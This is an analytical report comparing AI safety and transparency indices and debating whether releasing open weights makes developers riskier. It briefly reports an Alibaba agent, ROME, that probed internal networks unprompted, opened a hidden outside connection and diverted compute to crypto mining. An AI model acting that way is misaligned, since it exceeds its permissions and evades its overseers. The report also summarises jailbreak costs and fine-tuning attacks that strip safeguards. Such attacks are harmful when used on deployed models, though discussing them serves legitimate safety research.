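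Some of these improvements came from Meta answering the institute's survey, which asked in detail about whistleblowing policies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published such a policy. Returning the survey also counts in a company's favour under Information Sharing. Seven months earlier, Meta had earned no points for accountability in the Transparency Index, where one of the three accountability indicators is whether a company discloses a whistleblowing policy.

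### The 2026 framework and its critics

Meta's new framework, which reviewers read alongside the Muse Spark report, still allows open releases if the safeguards still work after outsiders train the model further. Meta also added provisions on loss of control, the danger that a model acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it.

The Muse Spark result shows how demanding the rule on open releases could be. Meta reduced the risk from high to moderate for a model on its own service, where it could screen requests and responses. It couldn't have screened downloaded copies, so under its own rules it would probably have needed new evidence, and perhaps new safeguards, to release the same model openly.

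Reviewers thought Meta had analysed threats well but given itself too much freedom. They complained that the framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk" and that Meta keeps its thresholds secret, so outsiders can't check whether it applied the high level correctly to Muse Spark or would do so for an open model. The institute advised Meta to make the thresholds measurable and set up audits.

The reviewers also criticised the framework's thin treatment of chemical and biological risks. This weakness matters more for Meta than it would for a developer with a weaker model, because these risks were the one area in which Muse Spark had reached the high level.

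Reviewers also criticised Meta for weakening its promise to pause. In its 2025 framework, Meta had committed to stop developing a model at the critical level. The panel made the same criticism of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one reviewer objected that all of them could relax their rules if competitors did not follow similar ones. A promise to pause matters most for an open developer, which cannot prevent misuse of the weights once it has released them.

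### Did closing the weights raise the score?

Meta gained 0.22 points between December 2025 and July 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth. It would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and Z.ai from 1.12 to 0.88.

The gain in points is harder to explain, because reviewers could give the fine-tuning indicator any weight. With equal weights, the switch to a closed flagship could have added at most 0.07 points, a third of the gain. Without those 0.07 points, Meta would have scored 1.25, a D instead of a D+, but still far ahead of Z.ai.

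The fine-tuning indicator accounted for less than 0.17 of Meta's score, however heavily reviewers weighted it. It belongs to the Current Harms domain, which makes up a sixth of the total, and Meta's D- in that domain means that the reviewers' average was below 1.0. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights and every reviewer had responded by giving it zero for the whole domain, it would still have scored about 1.15 and come fourth.

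Current Harms was the domain in which Meta's grade fell, and this lowered its overall score by between 0.05 and 0.17 points. The other five domains must have added between 0.27 and 0.39 points to produce the net gain. Closing the weights may have limited the drop in Current Harms, but it could have caused the overall rise only if it also influenced the grades in other domains.

Keeping its flagship closed may have helped Meta somewhat in Safety Frameworks, where reviewers consider monitoring and access control. But Meta scored 0.44 points above Z.ai, roughly as much as it earned in Current Harms and Safety Frameworks together. Most of Meta's rise more likely came from better testing, a fuller framework and answering the survey, all of which it could have done with an open flagship.

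Meta's next transparency score could rise or fall for similar reasons. With a closed flagship, Meta would lose up to five points compared with Llama 4. But the Muse Spark report covers at least two subjects on which Meta scored nothing in 2025: the results of risk tests before release and the names of outside evaluators. If Meta keeps publishing such reports, it could close its best models and still score higher than it did with Llama 4.

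### Why Meta opened its models and then closed some

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the main case for open release in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that companies want to train their own versions of a model, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. Meta had spent years building apps for phones whose makers set the rules, and it didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI too. Because it didn't make its money by selling access to models, giving them away cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI.

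Zuckerberg also claimed that open models would be safer than closed ones, because more people could examine them and because large institutions with good models could hold off attackers using the same models. The first point is stronger, though outsiders who find faults in an open model can't make everyone who has downloaded it install a repair. The second depends on defenders having more computing power than attackers and using it quickly enough.

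Meta later also defended open models on national security grounds. Its rules for Llama had forbidden military uses, but in November 2024 it made an exception for American agencies and contractors and four close allies. In September 2025 it extended the exception to NATO, European Union institutions and several other countries. Meta argued that open models suit sensitive work because a government can adapt them to secret data and run them on its own equipment, without sending anything to an outside company. Having the weights does make this possible, although a government could also license them privately for the same purpose.

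Zuckerberg had already qualified his position in a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, where he wrote that very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He told investors the same day that some models were becoming too large for most people to run, so publishing them might mainly help competitors. He said he expected Meta to keep releasing leading open models, and pointed out that it had never published everything.

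A model gets the same favourable entry on the fine-tuning indicator whether Meta holds it back because it is dangerous or to avoid helping rivals, but only the first reason matches what the panel wants. The letter came more than four months before the institute advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights, so that advice can't have prompted the change.

After Muse Spark, Meta released Muse Wonder as a closed model in October 2026 and published the weights of Muse Spark Open three days later. Neither release affected the July grades. If the institute treats Muse Wonder as Meta's next flagship, it will probably record that Meta protects its best weights and mention Muse Spark Open only in a note about other models, as it did with Llama 4 in 2026.

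## Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and IBM: how the choice of model and company sets the result

Eight companies appear in both the Transparency Index of December 2025 and the AI Safety Index of July 2026. Three of them (Meta, Alibaba and Mistral) had an open flagship in one and a closed flagship in the other, but this probably changed their scores very little. The choice of companies to rate matters more. IBM, Writer and AI21, the three most transparent companies, aren't in the AI Safety Index. Among the eight that are in both, the three with open flagships in 2025 averaged 29.7 points for transparency and the five with closed ones averaged 30.8, so open developers had no lead.

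### Which model stands for the company

| Company | Transparency Index, 2024 | Transparency Index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral 7B, open: 55 | Mistral Medium 3, closed: 18 | Mistral Large 3, open: F (0.33) |
| Alibaba | Not rated | Qwen 3, open: 26 | Qwen 3.5 Max, closed: D- (0.87) |
| Meta | Llama 2, open: 60 | Llama 4, open: 31 | Muse Spark, closed: D+ (1.32) |
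| DeepSeek | Not rated | DeepSeek-R1, open: 32 | DeepSeek V4, open: F (0.47) |
| IBM | Closed flagship: 64 | Granite 3.3, open: 95 | Not rated |

Mistral has gone from open models to closed ones and back. For 2025, Wan and colleagues chose Mistral Medium 3 themselves because Mistral had not sent them a report, and they wanted each company's flagship as of May 2025. Mistral Large 3 came too late to be chosen. The version in the AI Safety Index's benchmark results is numbered 2512, which suggests December 2025.

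Mistral's closed flagship explains only a small part of its fall from 55 points to 18. With an open flagship, Mistral could have earned the open-weights point and up to four more for basic information about the model. With all five points, it would have scored 23 and still come eleventh of thirteen, behind Alibaba. Fifteen of the 37 lost points were for information about what went into building the model, for which Mistral earned nothing in 2025.

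Alibaba publishes the weights of most Qwen models but keeps the Max versions closed, and the Future of Life Institute judged it on one of those, Qwen 3.5 Max. If Alibaba had released that model's weights, the fine-tuning indicator would have lowered its score by about 0.07 points with equal weighting, to 0.80, and it would still have placed sixth. If the Stanford team had judged it on a closed model, it would have lost about four points and stayed tenth.

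The choice of model could affect the result more through the benchmarks. Alibaba had the best average on HELM Safety, and the reviewers called its benchmark performance stronger than expected. Those results are for Qwen3.6-max-preview, another closed model, so they don't measure how safely Alibaba's downloadable models behave.

Even within one edition, an index may test more than one model as a company's flagship. The Future of Life Institute's staff used Grok 4.1 for xAI's risk tests, Grok 4.2 for fine-tuning and Grok 4.3 for the benchmarks. An F for xAI therefore covers several versions, but they are closely related, so this probably did little harm.

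Comparisons between open and closed developers depend much more on the choice of flagship. Based on the 2026 flagships, only DeepSeek and Mistral count as open among the eight shared companies, and they average 0.40 on the AI Safety Index against 1.63 for the six closed companies. If we keep the same safety scores but sort the companies by their 2025 flagships, the open group averages 0.89 and the closed group 1.59, so the gap shrinks from 1.23 to 0.70.

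### Why Mistral came last in safety

Mistral got a D- for Information Sharing and an F in the other five domains. Adding 0.07 for its open weights would raise its score to 0.40, still behind DeepSeek's 0.47. The Future of Life Institute advised Mistral to publish a safety framework and governance structure, engage with extreme risks, and improve its weak benchmark results.

Publishing a framework would probably help Mistral the most. If it had published one as good as Meta's, which got a C-, its total would have risen by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points, about three or four times the most it could lose directly on fine-tuning with equal weights. Mistral would then have passed DeepSeek but still had an F.

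Mistral has promised to do some of this. It signed the commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and Wan and colleagues list it among the companies that fully signed the European Union's Code of Practice. Signatories commit to thoroughly testing models that could pose systemic risks. The safety panel's staff found no public mention of tests for dangerous capabilities on Mistral Large 3. Mistral may have done some privately, since the code encourages companies to publish their documentation but can't require it. Reviewers gave the four companies without frameworks a little credit for signing commitments, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic".

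Mistral's benchmark results are bad on most measures. On AIR-Bench, its model appropriately refused 40% of harmful requests, while every other company's model refused at least 77%. It refused only 21% of requests involving system and operational risks, which include cybersecurity. It also did worst on a test of whether a model will lie under pressure, scoring 58.6 compared with OpenAI's 9.9 (lower is better).

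However, Mistral's HELM Safety result looks worse than it should. HELM Safety averages five tests, including BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias that counts an answer only if it exactly matches the expected one. Mistral scored 0.14 on BBQ, less than random guessing among the three options would earn, so the model was probably often answering in the wrong format. Google's model scored 0.00, but its published average of 0.87 leaves BBQ out. With BBQ included, Google's average would be 0.70. Without BBQ, Mistral's would rise from 0.67 to about 0.80, level with DeepSeek and Z.ai. Most of the published gap between Google and Mistral therefore comes from treating the two companies differently. This doesn't justify a better grade for Mistral, because its AIR-Bench score has no such problem.

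The reviewers also criticized Mistral's leaders, whom they considered the most dismissive of extreme risks among the nine companies. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, has called warnings about such risks "distraction tactics". He argues that some large companies exaggerate them to win regulations that would lock out smaller competitors. He sees AI's influence on how people think and vote as the bigger near-term danger. In 2024 he called the discussion of existential risk "ill defined" and said it lacked sufficient scientific evidence, including for the claim that language models could help people make biological weapons.

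Mensch has a point about what the panel measures. The institute lists loss of independent thinking and concentration of power, which are close to his main worries, among the harms that its index measures poorly. One indicator under Information Sharing covers whether a company's leaders publicly recognise that AI could be catastrophic, so a company whose chief executive sincerely doubts this will score badly on it, whatever the reasons for the doubt.

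His remark about biological weapons is less convincing now, because by June 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each concluded that their flagship models needed special safeguards against biological misuse. Mistral's model may be too weak to raise the same concern, but the company hasn't published tests that would show whether it is.

Mistral complained that the index penalises open efforts like its own, Axios reported. But its open weights lowered its score only slightly, and the complaint includes no reason why a company with open models can't also publish a safety framework.

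### Companies that don't answer

Mistral is also one of the few companies that neither wrote its own report for the Transparency Index in 2025 nor returned the AI Safety Index survey in 2026. It had written its own Transparency Index report in 2024. Wan and colleagues thank six people at Mistral, including Mensch, for engaging with their work, so the company knew about it.

In the Transparency Index, companies that wrote their own reports scored 54 in total, and the others scored 25. On 59% of the indicators about building a model, only companies with their own reports earned a point. To see whether the others are also more secretive in general, Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as the weights, a change log or the terms of use. The gap there was much smaller, with companies that had their own reports averaging 4.6 points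 out of six and the others 3.5.

A company can skip the report without losing much. Anthropic, like Mistral, wrote one in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by only five points. It had more public documentation for the team to find, and it discussed its draft scores with them at length. DeepSeek also replied to its draft, and the team names no other company without a report that replied.

The pattern is even clearer in the AI Safety Index, where the five companies that returned the survey took the first five places and the four that didn't took the last four. Returning the survey is only one of the 37 indicators, so it can't explain much of this directly, though the answers can also supply evidence for other indicators, as they did for Meta's whistleblowing policy. But careful companies are probably more willing to fill in a safety survey. Z.ai, which returned it, also finished only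 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which didn't.

A company that discloses nothing can get the same grade as one with a bad record. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F on governance, though some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" and others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. Meta got a D+ because it had described a reasonable policy, even though the reviewers believed that it had suppressed dissent. This grading is defensible if the aim is to push companies to write policies down, but it makes Mistral's F weak evidence about how the company treats its staff.

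Some survey answers also seem to be filed under the wrong company. Alibaba returned no survey, yet its entry on safety incidents includes detailed survey answers about emergency response, such as the ability to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours and a 24-hour duty roster. The answers are probably Z.ai's, since the institute lists incident response among Z.ai's strengths. The two companies' scores differ by 0.01 points, so the error could have decided which came fifth if a few reviewers credited the wrong company.

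### DeepSeek and Alibaba: similar disclosures, different grades

DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both had open flagship models, disclose almost the same things. In the 2025 Transparency Index they got the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators, and no other two companies matched more closely. Of the other 12, DeepSeek earned nine and Alibaba earned three.

The safety panel put them further apart, giving Alibaba 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. Alibaba's closed flagship could account for about 0.07 of that difference if the reviewers weighted every indicator equally, but they mostly gave other reasons. They credited Alibaba with good benchmark results and with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Alibaba also got a slightly better grade for Safety Frameworks because it had dedicated safety teams, though it had no framework.

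An incident with an experimental Alibaba agent called ROME seems to have done the company little harm. During a routine training run, ROME began probing Alibaba's internal network without being told to, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall caught it, and the company's researchers described the episode in a paper. The reviewers thought Alibaba had handled this properly. DeepSeek had a more ordinary failure, a database left open to anyone online. It never replied to the researchers who reported the problem, although it locked the database within about half an hour.

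The institute gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai identical advice to publish a full framework, set up a whistleblowing policy and stop relying on the government to decide what is safe. It also wrote that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment". Chinese law requires some things that count in the index, such as labelling AI output. But according to the institute, no binding national rule in China yet covers extreme risks, so a Chinese company that only follows the law will score badly in the domains about those risks.

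DeepSeek does better in the Transparency Index because of what it chooses to publish. It scored four of nine points for information about computing power and came third of thirteen companies, after IBM and Writer. It disclosed how long the final training run took, which hardware it used, who owned that hardware and how it divided computing power within the company. These details are useful to engineers, but the safety panel has no indicator for them, and DeepSeek publishes very little about what the panel does look for.

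### IBM and the question of who gets rated

IBM is the best example of an open developer that discloses nearly everything. It gained 31 points between 2024 and 2025, in the same period that its flagship went from closed to open. At most five or six of those points could have come from the weights. Six of its points were for information that no other company disclosed. IBM put the cost of building its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million:

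- $4 million for processing data
- $2 million for experiments to find good training settings
- $2 million for the final run of pre-training
- $2 million for post-training

According to Wan and colleagues, almost all of IBM's answers also followed the format of the examples they had provided. IBM's score of 95 may therefore partly reflect its skill at filling in forms, but the facts it disclosed are public, and any other company could have followed the same examples.

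The AI Safety Index doesn't assess whether IBM is also a safe developer. The Future of Life Institute mainly rates companies with the most capable models, and an eight-billion-parameter model that cost $10 million is not in that class. IBM, Writer and AI21 are missing because of the kind of models they make, so their absence isn't evidence of poor safety practices.

If the panel did grade IBM, the company's transparency might help it less than expected. IBM published test results for seven kinds of harm, including explicit content, discrimination, violence and leaking personal data. Risk Assessment covers loss of control and help with biological weapons and hacking, which a company with a small model has little reason to test for. IBM could get a poor grade for omitting tests that its model hardly needs.

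The selection rules also affect the bottom of the safety table. DeepSeek, which came eighth, is there because the institute kept it for one more edition. Mistral, which came last of nine, is probably there because the index must include a European company. Most of the nine build stronger models than Mistral, and nobody knows how it would compare with Cohere, Nvidia or IBM. The Stanford team also added Mistral to represent Europe.

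The Transparency Index is missing several companies. Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, Apple, Adobe, Baidu and 01.AI declined to take part, and Stability AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) didn't respond. One company said this sort of transparency wasn't appropriate for firms that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers all sell to businesses. Microsoft, Nvidia, Stability AI and Z.ai have published the weights of important models, so including them could have raised or lowered the average for open developers.

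### The eight companies in both indices

| Company | Transparency, December 2025 | Safety, July 2026 | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (46) | 1st (2.66) | 0 |
| Google | 2nd (41) | 3rd (2.01) | 1 |
| OpenAI | 3rd (35) | 2nd (2.28) | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 4th (32) | 7th (0.47) | 3 |
| Meta | 5th (31) | 4th (1.32) | 1 |
| Alibaba | 6th (26) | 5th (0.87) | 1 |
| Mistral | 7th (18) | 8th (0.33) | 1 |
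| xAI | 8th (14) | 6th (0.65) | 2 |

The two orders are fairly similar. Their Spearman rank correlation is about 0.79, on a scale where 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The squared changes in rank add up to 18, so with eight companies the correlation is 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63). If the two orders were unrelated, a match at least this close would happen by chance only once or twice in a hundred tries.

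DeepSeek's position differs most between the two rankings, with a drop of three places, and without it the correlation would be 0.93 instead of 0.79. Its open weights don't explain the drop. Removing the five transparency indicators that releasing weights most obviously helps with, and adding 0.07 to the safety scores of DeepSeek and Mistral, changes neither ranking.

Most of the agreement between the two rankings comes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which fill the top three places in both. Among the other five companies, which include DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, the correlation is only 0.2, so a company's result in one index is a poor guide to its result in the other.

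The Stanford team settled its transparency scores in 2025, while the safety panel's evidence runs to June 2026. Using the safety scores from December 2025, the same month as the transparency results, partly solves this problem, but that edition didn't include Mistral. For the other seven companies, the correlation between safety and transparency was 0.71 with the December safety scores and 0.75 with the July ones, so the time gap doesn't seem to have hidden a closer match. In December, though, xAI had the largest gap between its two rankings, coming fourth of the seven for safety and last for transparency.

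With only eight companies, one or two changes in rank can shift these figures a lot, and all eight are prominent enough for both groups to want to rate them. The models also differ between the indices. For example, Anthropic's flagship was Claude 4 in one and Claude Opus 4.7 in the other. DeepSeek is the only company of the eight that both groups judged on an open model, so the comparison can't show how open developers in general fare across the two indices.

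## Whether releasing weights makes a developer safer or riskier

Releasing a model's weights makes it easier to study but harder to control, and there is good evidence for both effects. Outsiders can examine a released model in ways that a closed service doesn't allow, although they learn little from the weights about its training data or the developer's own tests. They can also remove its safeguards, and almost every defence researchers have tried has failed quickly. It is less clear how much extra harm results. Sexual images made without the consent of the people shown have already caused harm. Evidence of extra harm from cyberattacks was thin in 2024 but has become much stronger in 2026.

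*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces the benefits and risks of open models to the same five properties: more people can get them, users can modify them more freely, users can run them on their own machines, the developer can't take them back, and the developer can't see how people use them. Bommasani and Klyman, from the Transparency Index team, worked on the paper, along with people from Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative. These four organisations publish, host or campaign for open models, which may have inclined the group towards the benefits, though the paper describes the risks carefully.

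### The case for credit

Researchers who hold the weights can look inside a model, alter it and see what changes, and keep using the same version for years. Customers of a closed service can rarely do any of this. Closed developers regularly retire old models, which prevents other researchers from repeating an experiment, and their safety filters block some legitimate research. Kapoor and colleagues cite a team that used an unfiltered model to simulate how people behave, including the toxic things they say. Most closed models would have suppressed the results. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in its 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that some of its own safety research also needs access to weights.

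Access also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. If a company says its model refuses to help with a crime, anyone with the weights can test the refusals, and the company can't ban them or change the model during the tests. Those who favour a penalty can reply that people test closed models all the time. Most of the flagships with benchmark results in the AI Safety Index were closed, and FAR.AI's leaderboard covers only closed models. So outsiders can check how a model answers questions without its weights, but they need the weights to study its internal workings or to find out how it behaves after someone has modified it. Modification is mainly a worry for models that people can modify.

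Open weights let users keep their data private and rely on a model that nobody can withdraw, but victims of misuse don't share those benefits. It is therefore odd to weigh privacy against misuse in a single safety grade, though the AI Safety Index includes both.

In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the institute's director, James Landay, argues that closed models let a few firms decide who gets access, at what price and with whose values. He also thinks the US government's order against Anthropic's models is a preview of how access could become a bargaining chip in trade disputes. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that a closed developer decides alone what its model will and won't do, whereas people who build on an open model can set different limits.

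Open weights may spread control over AI models less than they seem to. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads from the site, so a few developers' choices still become the defaults for many other people. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices. Meta's release spared other people that expense, but it didn't give them the means to build the next model. Open weights also let users change a model's limits, including by removing all of them.

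### The case for a penalty

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also weaken safeguards. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set it.

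Closed models fail too. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is inherently safer, and FAR.AI put the price of defeating Grok 4.5 at $58, which suggests they were right. But a closed developer can repair or withdraw a faulty model, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

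Open developers can also see less of how people use their models. They still have some options, because many people rent large open models from hosting companies, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that a dedicated host knows which models its customers are running. A developer could arrange some monitoring with the hosts, but someone with bad intentions and enough hardware could avoid them.

Open models also involve more groups than closed ones. One group trains the model, another modifies it and a third builds a product on it, often in different countries. If the product does harm, it is hard to say who is responsible, because any of them could have introduced the fault.

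The case for the penalty is strongest where harm has already happened. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Better safeguards on future models would not affect the copies already in circulation.

### Marginal risk

Neither list of arguments settles how much a release matters, because people could already do many harmful things without it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or existing tools such as web search. They set out six steps for estimating it and tried them on two kinds of misuse. One was automated vulnerability detection, using software to find security flaws in other people's programs. Their answers in 2024 were as follows.

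1. *Identify the threat.* The attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states, looking for flaws they can exploit.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* Attackers already have an advantage, because they need only one flaw, whereas defenders must deal with all of them. Sophisticated attackers were using automated tools long before language models.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Companies protect their systems in layers, so that a single flaw doesn't expose everything. They also run detection tools on their own software and pay outsiders who report bugs.
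4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. Closed models were easier to monitor, but a company would struggle to tell an attacker looking for flaws from an engineer doing the same job legitimately.
5. *Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.* Defenders can use language models too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers have.
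6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low in this case but considerable for their other example, sexual images altered or generated without the subject's consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models let non-experts make them of specific people on an ordinary laptop or phone. There were already documented victims, and no good technical defence.

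The comparison shows that the same five properties of open models led to opposite answers, which a rater who treats every release as equally dangerous would miss. Kapoor and colleagues also applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. Those six may still be correct, but they couldn't show by themselves that open models had increased the risk.

The method has limits, several of which its creators acknowledged. It can't be used to weigh the added harm against the benefits of a release or the drawbacks of not releasing. It covers only dangers people have already identified, and its creators left out scenarios in which AI itself takes control. The results also depend on the point of comparison, since an open model may add a lot of risk compared with a web search but very little compared with a closed model that has weak safeguards.

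According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), comparing an open model with the alternatives on release day doesn't settle how much harm the model could do later, because people can fine-tune it further and its reasoning ability makes any successful misuse more practical. Most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

### What changed in cybersecurity

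In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had strong abilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed. However, an assessment published twelve days earlier by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also identified GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model for cyber work.

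The code that fixes a browser's security flaw is sometimes public before users receive the update. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the independent research group Epoch AI, includes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to visit a website.

These tests are evidence of what the model can do, not of what criminals have done with it. Lambert, who generally favours open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month, and he saw little public sign that much had changed. He returned to the question after a run of critical security disclosures in October, including one in the programming language PHP.

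Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" understates the disruption for anyone who wasn't expecting a turbulent period. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, an attacker would still have to set up the website and get people to visit it. He expects open models to speed up an existing problem, and he had criticised predictions that they would cripple the internet.

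His evidence counts against the most dramatic forecasts, but a month or two without a disaster is weak evidence against slower harm. Attackers need time to build on a new tool, and victims often discover a break-in long after it happened. Kapoor and colleagues would have to change their answer on evidence if they ran their six steps again, because an open model can now do what they had no record of anyone doing with one. Their assumption that defenders keep better access to the best tools still holds, but only while open models lag behind closed ones. For a model like GLM-5.3, the right answer is probably no longer "low".

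### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed models overall and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the overall figure by finding the first publicly available closed model that matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

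The lag depends on the measurement date. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. Another strong open release would shorten it again. Raschka also compares only public models, and labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

On cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI had tested the older GLM-5.2, released in June, and put it four to seven months behind. The four-month figure came from 70 small tasks testing particular skills, and the seven-month figure from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. The attack on one of these networks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The networks have no active defenders,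 so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

AISI put the gap at six to ten months for models from January to September 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. Barry's later, larger figure doesn't show that it widened again, because Epoch AI used a different measure and a newer model.

Other estimates vary with the test. Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months on its general index for January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post, uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

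| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
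| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks probably matters most here. Developers can train on public benchmark questions, deliberately or not, and open developers may have done this more than closed ones. If so, the three-month figure understates how far open models lag on unfamiliar work.

Whatever the true lag, open models are cheap to use. At the developers' list prices, AISI's longest test runs cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did worse, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

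### Why a short lag cuts both ways

When open models are close behind closed ones, any single open release adds less risk, because someone who wants to misuse a model may be able to use a closed one or download a similar open one instead. For example, when Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher, had been available to download for 27 days. Ergo therefore gave a misuser almost nothing new, at least in general ability.

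Suppose a downloadable model of a certain ability causes a fixed amount of extra harm each month, and another company would have released an equivalent model a few months later anyway. The first release then adds only those few months of harm. If three companies release equivalent models a month apart, stopping the first would prevent one month of harm, and stopping either of the others would prevent none. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own release made little difference, even though there would have been no such harm if none of them had released.

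A closed model gives misusers an alternative to an open one only if its safeguards are weak. A misuser could get past Grok 4.5's safeguards for very little money, so an open model with the same abilities would add little danger. FAR.AI spent the equivalent of more than $14,000 on Claude Fable 5 without finding a reliable attack. An open model that matched Fable would therefore give people something they couldn't easily get otherwise, even if it came out only three months after Fable.

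The stakes of releasing weights also rise as the best models improve, even for a developer that stays about two months behind them. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. The lag had hardly changed, but the 2026 models could do far more, including much more dangerous work.

A short lag also leaves less time to prepare. AISI describes the gap as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open models had made it pointless to debate withholding such abilities. That seems too strong,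 since a head start of several months let defenders find thousands of flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first. But somebody still has to fix each flaw and get the update to users, and the Firefox experiment shows how an attacker could exploit the delay.

### Safeguards that survive release

A developer could answer much of the case for a penalty by building safeguards that outsiders can't remove. Most attempts have added safeguards after the model has learned the dangerous material, by training it to refuse or to "unlearn" what it knows. Casper and colleagues found that people can usually undo this training within dozens of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Some teams report defences that last for thousands of steps, but when other researchers attacked them, the best lasted several hundred.

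O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop models from learning the material at all. The team, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from an ordinary collection of text. For the others, the researchers first removed documents related to biological weapons, flagging any that contained at least two terms from a list of key terms. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, for the final stage only, a second program checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones.

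They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard test, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model couldn't compare the options.

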